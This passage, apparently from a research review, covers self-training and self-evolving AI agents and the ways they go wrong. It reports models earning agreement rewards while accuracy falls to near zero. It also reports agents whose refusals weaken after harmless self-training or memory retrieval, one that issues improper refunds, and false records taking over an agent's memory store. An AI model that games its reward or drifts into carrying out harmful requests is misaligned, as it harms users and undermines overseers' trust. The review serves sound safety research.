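| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
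| Off | Matching the real output | Under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | Under 1% | 18–38% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the gate was on. Without the gate, the Python models trained on agreement reached near-perfect agreement and almost zero accuracy within about 200 steps. An ambiguous program has no single correct output, but the model can still earn the full reward by always giving the same answer.

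Pu and colleagues also found that rewarding the task writer based on real outputs made this collapse happen sooner in Python. They suggest that clean, well-structured tasks make it easier for the predictions to agree on a wrong answer. In the mini-language, though, the same setup had higher final accuracy than the fully self-scored one (38 versus 18 per cent), so the effect may not be general.

### More successes from fewer solutions

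Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while reducing the number of problems it can solve given several attempts. Suppose a model starts with a 40 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Given eight attempts per problem, it will solve about 98 of them. After training, it always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the rest. Its single-attempt success rate has risen to 50 per cent, but with eight attempts per problem it now solves only 50 problems, down from about 98.

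Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measured this narrowing in a model that wrote its own mathematics questions and trained on its own most common answers. They tested it on 500 separate problems, with eight attempts each:

| Round | Success on one attempt | At least one success in eight | Distinct correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
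| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, accuracy still rose slightly, but the number of distinct methods had begun to fall. By round 15 every measure had dropped, so the early loss of variety may have been a warning sign. Wu and others (2024), whose work Lin summarises, saw a clearer split: single-attempt success rose while variety and performance on unfamiliar problems fell.

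Easy problems also tend to supply far more of the training data than hard ones. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at every problem and trains only on the successes. On average, a problem it solves 90 per cent of the time supplies about 14 training examples, while one it solves 5 per cent of the time supplies fewer than one. In 44 per cent of cases (0.95¹⁶), the hard problem supplies none. The next version is then better at easy problems, and the imbalance grows.

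DreamGym and the mathematics system counter this by choosing problems of medium difficulty. But the mathematics system estimates difficulty from how often the model's answers agree, so if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a problem, the system will classify the problem as easy and discard it.

### False data or unstable optimisation

The failure with the "put" command arose because the simulator returned an outcome that could not have happened. A better optimiser would only have made an agent learn the useless command faster from this false data. In Lin's collapse, the outcomes were real because the grader ran every solution, so the problem must lie mainly in how the algorithm used correct rewards. Replacing the model's attempts with real experience would not help, since they already were real experience, although critics of self-training sometimes cite such cases as model collapse.

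The experiments by Pu and colleagues further separate the causes. With rewards based on real outputs and no gate, training collapsed in Python but not in the mini-language, where outputs were never ambiguous, so the generated tasks caused that collapse. With rewards for agreement, ungated training failed in both languages. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics of optimisation, but bad tasks probably still contributed. An ungated mini-language program can fail to run, for example because it divides by zero, and the model is still rewarded for answering it consistently. Training with the same reward did not fail when a gate removed such tasks.

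The decline in the mathematics system is harder to attribute. The model trained on its own most common answers, some of which were wrong, and each round used new output from the latest version, much as in the replacement experiments on model collapse. The wrong answers and the repeated narrowing of the model's output could both have contributed, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

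### Keeping the loop stable

The gated runs in Python are the best evidence that self-training can be stable. Accuracy rose from 14 to about 70 per cent, and none of these runs collapsed in up to 700 steps. The gate only had to check whether each task had a definite answer, not whether the model's predictions were right.

However, the gate has to be strict. Pu and colleagues let it admit a fraction of the faulty tasks while the model trained on agreement. When it admitted 5 per cent of them, accuracy on separate test problems barely changed, but the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Test accuracy was still 65 per cent when the gate admitted 20 per cent of the faulty tasks, but fell below 1 per cent when it admitted 40 per cent. A developer watching only the test results would have had little warning. A broader set of tests was even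 less informative, because its average was still slightly above the starting level at 40 per cent.

A strict gate also does not keep the system supplied with new tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the model's proposed tasks were suitable for training, and progress stopped. Loosening the gate made things worse, even after 150 stable steps. Pu and colleagues recommend adding tasks from outside the system instead.

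*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that demonstrated self-improvement was stronger when the evaluator was more reliable. It was strongest with formal checkers and weakest when a model judged itself unaided. Real outcomes can also supply a training signal directly. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), agents predict the next state and earn a reward when the prediction is close in meaning to what the environment returned. Adding this to ordinary training on task success raised scores by 6.9 percentage points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on a customer-service benchmark.

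Another approach is to stop before the loop runs out of useful data. Wang and colleagues estimate this with a quantity they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how hard this small model finds the next round's text, compared with the text it trained on. In symbols, the gain in round t is

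C_t = ℓ(D_t) − ℓ(D_{t−1})

where D_t is the data from round t and ℓ is the average surprise per token, meaning the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model gave to it. If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds (a measure of how different their distributions are) plus the change in entropy. Training stops once the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

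In the mathematics system, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Across six self-training methods over 15 rounds, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training then gave an average accuracy of 46.3 per cent, compared with 39.0 per cent for continuing to the end, and was within one percentage point of the accuracy at the best possible stopping time.

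A low gain does not always mean that two rounds contain the same material. Suppose one round has two equally common kinds of solution, and the next has only one of them. The small model predicts that kind exactly as well as before, so the gain is zero even though half the variety is gone. A high gain is not always good either, because false or meaningless text can also be hard to predict. The measure is useful as a warning, but it can't replace checking whether the answers are right.

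One of the six methods, Absolute Zero, checks answers by running code, and its accuracy also eventually declined. This decline is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, which used a similar design and remained stable. Wang and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, while Pu and colleagues tested mainly on code, and the two groups trained for different lengths of time, so a good checker may delay the decline in some settings without preventing it.

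External data can prolong the gains from the training loop. When the gains stopped, Wang and colleagues added outside problems that resembled the ones the model was getting wrong and that it had not already learned. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 55.7 per cent. Choosing problems only for being new to the model worked less well.

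## Bias and loss of safety in agents that learn from their own trajectories

The self-training experiments above measured how many problems an agent solved. An agent can solve more problems while becoming more biased or more willing to carry out harmful requests, and its success rate will not reflect this if all the training tasks are harmless. These changes can happen when a model trains on its own output, which updates its weights, or when an agent with fixed weights retrieves notes on its earlier tasks from memory.

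### When feedback amplifies a bias

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of a program that tags photos of women who work in hospitals. Two thirds of the women are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the photos shows which is which. A program that always picks the most likely label will tag every new photo "nurse". If people post the photos with these tags and the next version trains on them, the share of "nurse" labels in the training data rises. A program that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time leaves the share unchanged, but it labels only about 56 per cent of the photos correctly, compared with 67 per cent for the first program.

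Their stability condition depends on the share of human labels and on the calibration error δ, which limits how far the bias of a model's outputs can differ, on average, from the bias of its training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the latest model labels k. These join all the earlier data, and a new model trains on the total. However many rounds follow, the model's bias differs from that of the original human data by at most

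δ × (m + k) / m

This is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

The formula has the same form as the earlier limit of b/p for a generator with a systematic shift, but δ replaces b and the human share of new labels replaces p.

The theorem assumes that δ does not grow with the dataset and that the program's tags do not affect which photos people take. An agent breaks the second assumption because its policy determines which states it sees next. The formula can still serve as a guide for agents, but the theorem does not guarantee that it holds for them.

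Taori and Hashimoto tested the condition on images and text. In photos of activities that mostly showed women, such as cooking, 70 per cent of the human labels were female, compared with 90 per cent of the first model's. With δ at 20 percentage points, the theorem's limits are above 100 per cent, so they are useless. After 16 rounds, the female share had reached 95 per cent when half the labels came from humans and 97 per cent when a fifth did. Labels for activities that mostly showed men became more male. An image classifier with a small calibration error was much more stable. Half its images showed dogs, and after 90 rounds its share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

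For text, the generation method mattered most. With random sampling, the average number of quotation marks, a rough measure of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, more than the theorem predicted from the first model's measured error. Toxicity stayed at 14.5 per cent with sampling and fell to 11.5 per cent with beam search, although 23 per cent of the human text was toxic.

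### Fairness collapse, measure by measure

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) use "fairness collapse" to mean bias that grows before a language model shows strong signs of getting worse. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, and then on biographies it generated itself. In one version, the model continued a real biography from its first 30 tokens, so nearly half of the "synthetic" text was human-written. In the other, it saw three real biographies and wrote a new one.

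The main measure is a gender gap in recognising professions. The model reads a real biography and chooses between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each of the 28 professions, the researchers calculated the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies, then took the root mean square of these differences.

This table compares the model before and after five rounds of synthetic training. The last column shows a control that trained repeatedly on the human biographies, for one fewer round in total.

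| Measure | Before | Continued biographies | New biographies | Human text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap in recognising professions, points | 13.2 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 12.6 |
| SoFA score for gender stereotypes | 0.51 | 1.02 | 0.71 | – |
| Likelihood gap on CrowS-Pairs, a stereotype test | 2.93 | 4.05 | 3.93 | – |
| Stereotyped sentence preferred, CrowS-Pairs | 57.8% | 55.6% | 58.8% | – |
| Likelihood gap between men's and women's biographies | 0.093 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.103 |
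| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 42.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% | 34.6% |
| Perplexity on the latest training text | 16.1 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 12.0 |

With continued biographies, the gender gap rose to 15.8 in the first round while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. This supports the claim that bias can grow before accuracy changes much. By the fifth round, the model recognised female nurses 43 percentage points more often than male nurses, up from 9. For attorneys, the gap in favour of men grew from 21 to 49 points.

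Other measures don't show a steady collapse. With new biographies, the gender gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then returned almost to its starting value. The model had become much less accurate by then, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the model was guessing more about everyone. Its preference for stereotyped sentences rose and fell without a clear trend. The MMLU score and the likelihood gap between men's and women's biographies also worsened with training on human text alone, so synthetic text was not necessary for either change. Perplexity improved in every column, but this only means each model could predict its own training text better.

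Proskurina and colleagues also tried restarting from the original model in each round, and conclude that this partly reduces fairness collapse. The gender gap did end slightly lower with continued biographies, at 17.9 instead of 19.4, but it ended higher with new biographies, at 18.9 instead of 13.5. These figures all come from one small model and one dataset, so it is too early to treat the profession gap as a general early warning.

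### Weaker refusals after harmless self-training

A model can also lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call this kind of unintended harmful change *misevolution*. They studied four ways it can happen: through changes to the model's weights, its memory, the tools it makes or adopts, and the workflow that organises its steps.

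Four models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own coding problems, all gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests afterwards. On HarmBench, a set of 400 such requests, the share of safe responses from a coding model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 63.5 per cent. The same model refused 50 of 160 separate requests for malicious software before self-training and only one afterwards. Its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 54.0 to 72.6 per cent, so it did not show the collapse in ability seen in other self-training runs.

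SEAgent, which operates a computer and chooses practice tasks based on its recent failures, completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of test cases before training and 55.3 per cent after. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent on phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent in tests involving captchas.

Shao and colleagues found only ordinary coding tasks in Absolute Zero's generated data, so harmful training examples did not cause the safety loss. When they collected the correct solutions and trained the original coding model to imitate them, its safe responses fell even further, to 52.25 per cent. They suggest that optimisation pressure is the main cause. The experiment shows that the damage can occur without reinforcement learning. But both methods used self-generated problems, so it can't show whether the same amount of training on human-written code would have been safer.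 Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals.

### Harmless memories that encourage action

An agent can become less safe even when its weights stay fixed. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent, solve software problems for three rounds and summarise useful strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, the agent's refusal rate for malicious software requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share it successfully carried out rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

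Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this effect in seven language models from 2024 and 2025. The agents first completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household and stored lessons from them. On later tasks, they retrieved the three most relevant lessons. When the researchers fixed the collection of lessons in advance, every model carried out a larger share of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks, with increases of 1.8 to 14 percentage points.

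A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and expanded the agent's general instructions to the same average length. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful browser tasks that each agent carried out, this time with an agent that kept adding lessons as it worked:

| Model | No lessons | With lessons | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
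| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length alone therefore explains little of the increase. However, the longer instructions may have made some agents more careful, because GPT-4o added detail while keeping the original safety requirements. In the household tests, Claude carried out fewer harmful tasks with the longer instructions than without them.

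Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the lack of refusals in the lessons. An agent that has only done harmless tasks has many examples of carrying out a task and none of declining one. Retrieving more lessons made the agents less safe, even though each lesson was harmless on its own.

Human annotators also examined cases where the lessons changed a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the agent applied a general procedure or an action, such as lighting something, that is dangerous in some settings. But in 18 to 39 per cent of the household cases, depending on the model, the lessons mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly. In those cases, the agent may have become better at carrying out a harmful task rather than more willing to attempt it.

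An agent can pick up a specific bad habit from its memories. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent's records showed a success rate of 99.5 per cent for refunds and 2 per cent for explaining company policy. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, the agent issued a full refund. Across 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, GPT-5 acted badly in 14 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. None of the models did so without memories. The researchers wrote the records to reward the wrong action, so the test shows how strongly a misleading history can influence an agent, but not how often ordinary work produces such a history.

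### Reused tools and rearranged workflows

Agents can store programs as well as lessons. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of similar tasks, such as unpacking an ordinary archive and then one that might contain a malicious file path. The agents could write a tool for the first task and reuse it for the second. Across eight models, 65.5 per cent of the second tasks ended unsafely, either because the tool was vulnerable or because the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In a separate test, agents had to build tools from public software projects that contained hidden malicious code, and even the best model refused only 7.3 per cent of the projects.

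A system can also become less safe by changing how it uses a model, even if the model itself stays the same. An automatic search for a better coding workflow produced one that generates three answers and selects one. Coding accuracy rose from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, but the refusal rate for requests to write malicious software fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request could also be the most dangerous one.

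### False records in a store the agent writes to itself

Memory can also change what an agent treats as true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied this with an invented figure for a made-up company and a false version that differed by one digit. The store began with ten records, nine of them false. The agent then repeated three steps 150 times:

1. It retrieved eight records at random.
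2. It used them to answer a question about the company.
3. It added its answer to the store as a new record.

No record was ever removed from the store, so the one true record from the start remained. Even an agent that gave only false answers could reach at most 159 false records out of 160, or 99.4 per cent.

In most runs, the share of false records ended near one extreme or the other. Across five models with 44 runs each, false records took over in 173 runs and largely gave way to true ones in 39. The false share ended between about 31 and 51 per cent in only 8 runs, whereas an even spread would have put about 45 runs in that range.

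An average hides this split. If four stores end up 99 per cent false and one ends up 7 per cent false, the mean is about 81 per cent, which is not close to the figure for any store. In the experiment, only 8.2 per cent of the runs ended close to the overall mean, while 68.2 per cent ended close to the median. If a remedy worked completely for a few stores and did nothing for the rest, an average could also make it look as if it had helped every store a little.

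The split comes from feedback between the store and the agent. The more false records the agent retrieves, the more likely it is to repeat the false figure, and the new record then affects later retrievals. When Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a program that gave a false answer 30 per cent of the time regardless of the records, 113 of 300 runs ended in a middle range.

Small early differences can decide how much of an agent's store ends up false. In each of two runs of the same model, seven of the eight records in the first retrieval were false. One agent answered correctly, and its store ended up 6.9 per cent false. The other repeated the false figure, and its store ended up 99.4 per cent false.

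Chen and colleagues then forced the agent to write 15 true records at different times. False records took over in 20 per cent of runs when the true records came first, 33 per cent when they were evenly spaced and 40 per cent when they came last, compared with 47 per cent without them. Arithmetic explains much of the difference. Fifteen true records at the start reduce the false share of the store from 90 per cent to 36 per cent (9 of 25). If they are added at the end and all the other new records are false, the store is still 90 per cent false. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, and early records helped less than the researchers had predicted. However, the order was the same in a test with 220 runs per schedule.

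A consistency check made matters worse when most records in the store were already false. It admitted new records that agreed with the majority, so it accepted the false figure and rejected corrections. The share of false records ended at about 99.3 per cent for every model. When most records were true, the same check helped or did no harm. Labelling each record with its source helped only when the source was evidence of whether the record was true.

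These results apply most directly to facts the model doesn't know. In tests on 36 real facts, models shown only false records repeated the false answer 71 per cent of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41 per cent for those they knew best. Retrieving records by similarity instead of at random reduced the takeover rate by 50 percentage points in stores where most records were true at the start, but slightly increased it where most were false.

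### Remedies that recover part of the loss

Shao and colleagues tested a remedy for each route except tool creation. The first row below shows results for Absolute Zero's general 7-billion-parameter model, and the other rows show results for the agents described above.

| Remedy | Measure | Original agent | After self-improvement | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 1,000 safety examples | Safe responses | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
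| Instruction to treat memories only as references | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Safety instruction when selecting an answer | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

None of these remedies fully restored the original behaviour. The instruction about memories did not reduce coding success on a test of 50 problems, so it seems to be a partial remedy with little drawback. Asking agents to check the safety of outside projects had a much larger effect, raising the best model's refusals of malicious projects from 7.3 to 69.0 per cent. Shao and colleagues do not report how often the same request made agents reject harmless projects.

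Zhao and colleagues found that a GPT-4o agent's rate of unsafe actions rose much less when they added records of refusing harmful tasks to its memory, even if the memory also contained records of carrying out such tasks. But the agent then succeeded less often on harmless tasks because it sometimes refused those as well.

To reduce repetitive text, Taori and Hashimoto deliberately overfitted the model so its beam-search output would resemble random samples from its training data. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599. Few developers would accept that increase, and random sampling gave a similar result without it.

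### Gradual decline, plateaus and sudden jumps

The tests of SEAgent, SE-Agent and the coding workflow compare performance only before and after self-improvement, so they can't show whether the decline was continuing. The tool experiments measure how often agents behave unsafely but don't track how this changes over time.

The best evidence that safety problems grow gradually comes from Absolute Zero. Shao and colleagues repeated the training for 200 steps and tested two models every ten steps. The share of safe responses fluctuated but drifted downwards throughout.

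Zhao and colleagues mostly saw unsafe actions rise early and then plateau when agents used retrieved lessons. They also ran one agent for more than 800 steps and describe its safety as continuing to decline. Its rate of unsafe actions rose from about 52 to 55 per cent, an increase of roughly 20 of the 657 test tasks. This is better evidence that the problem persisted than that it kept growing quickly.

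A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which a model playing the customer rated each reply. They tested the agent on ten questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to favour refunds. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of that change precisely, but its cause is fairly clear from the logs.
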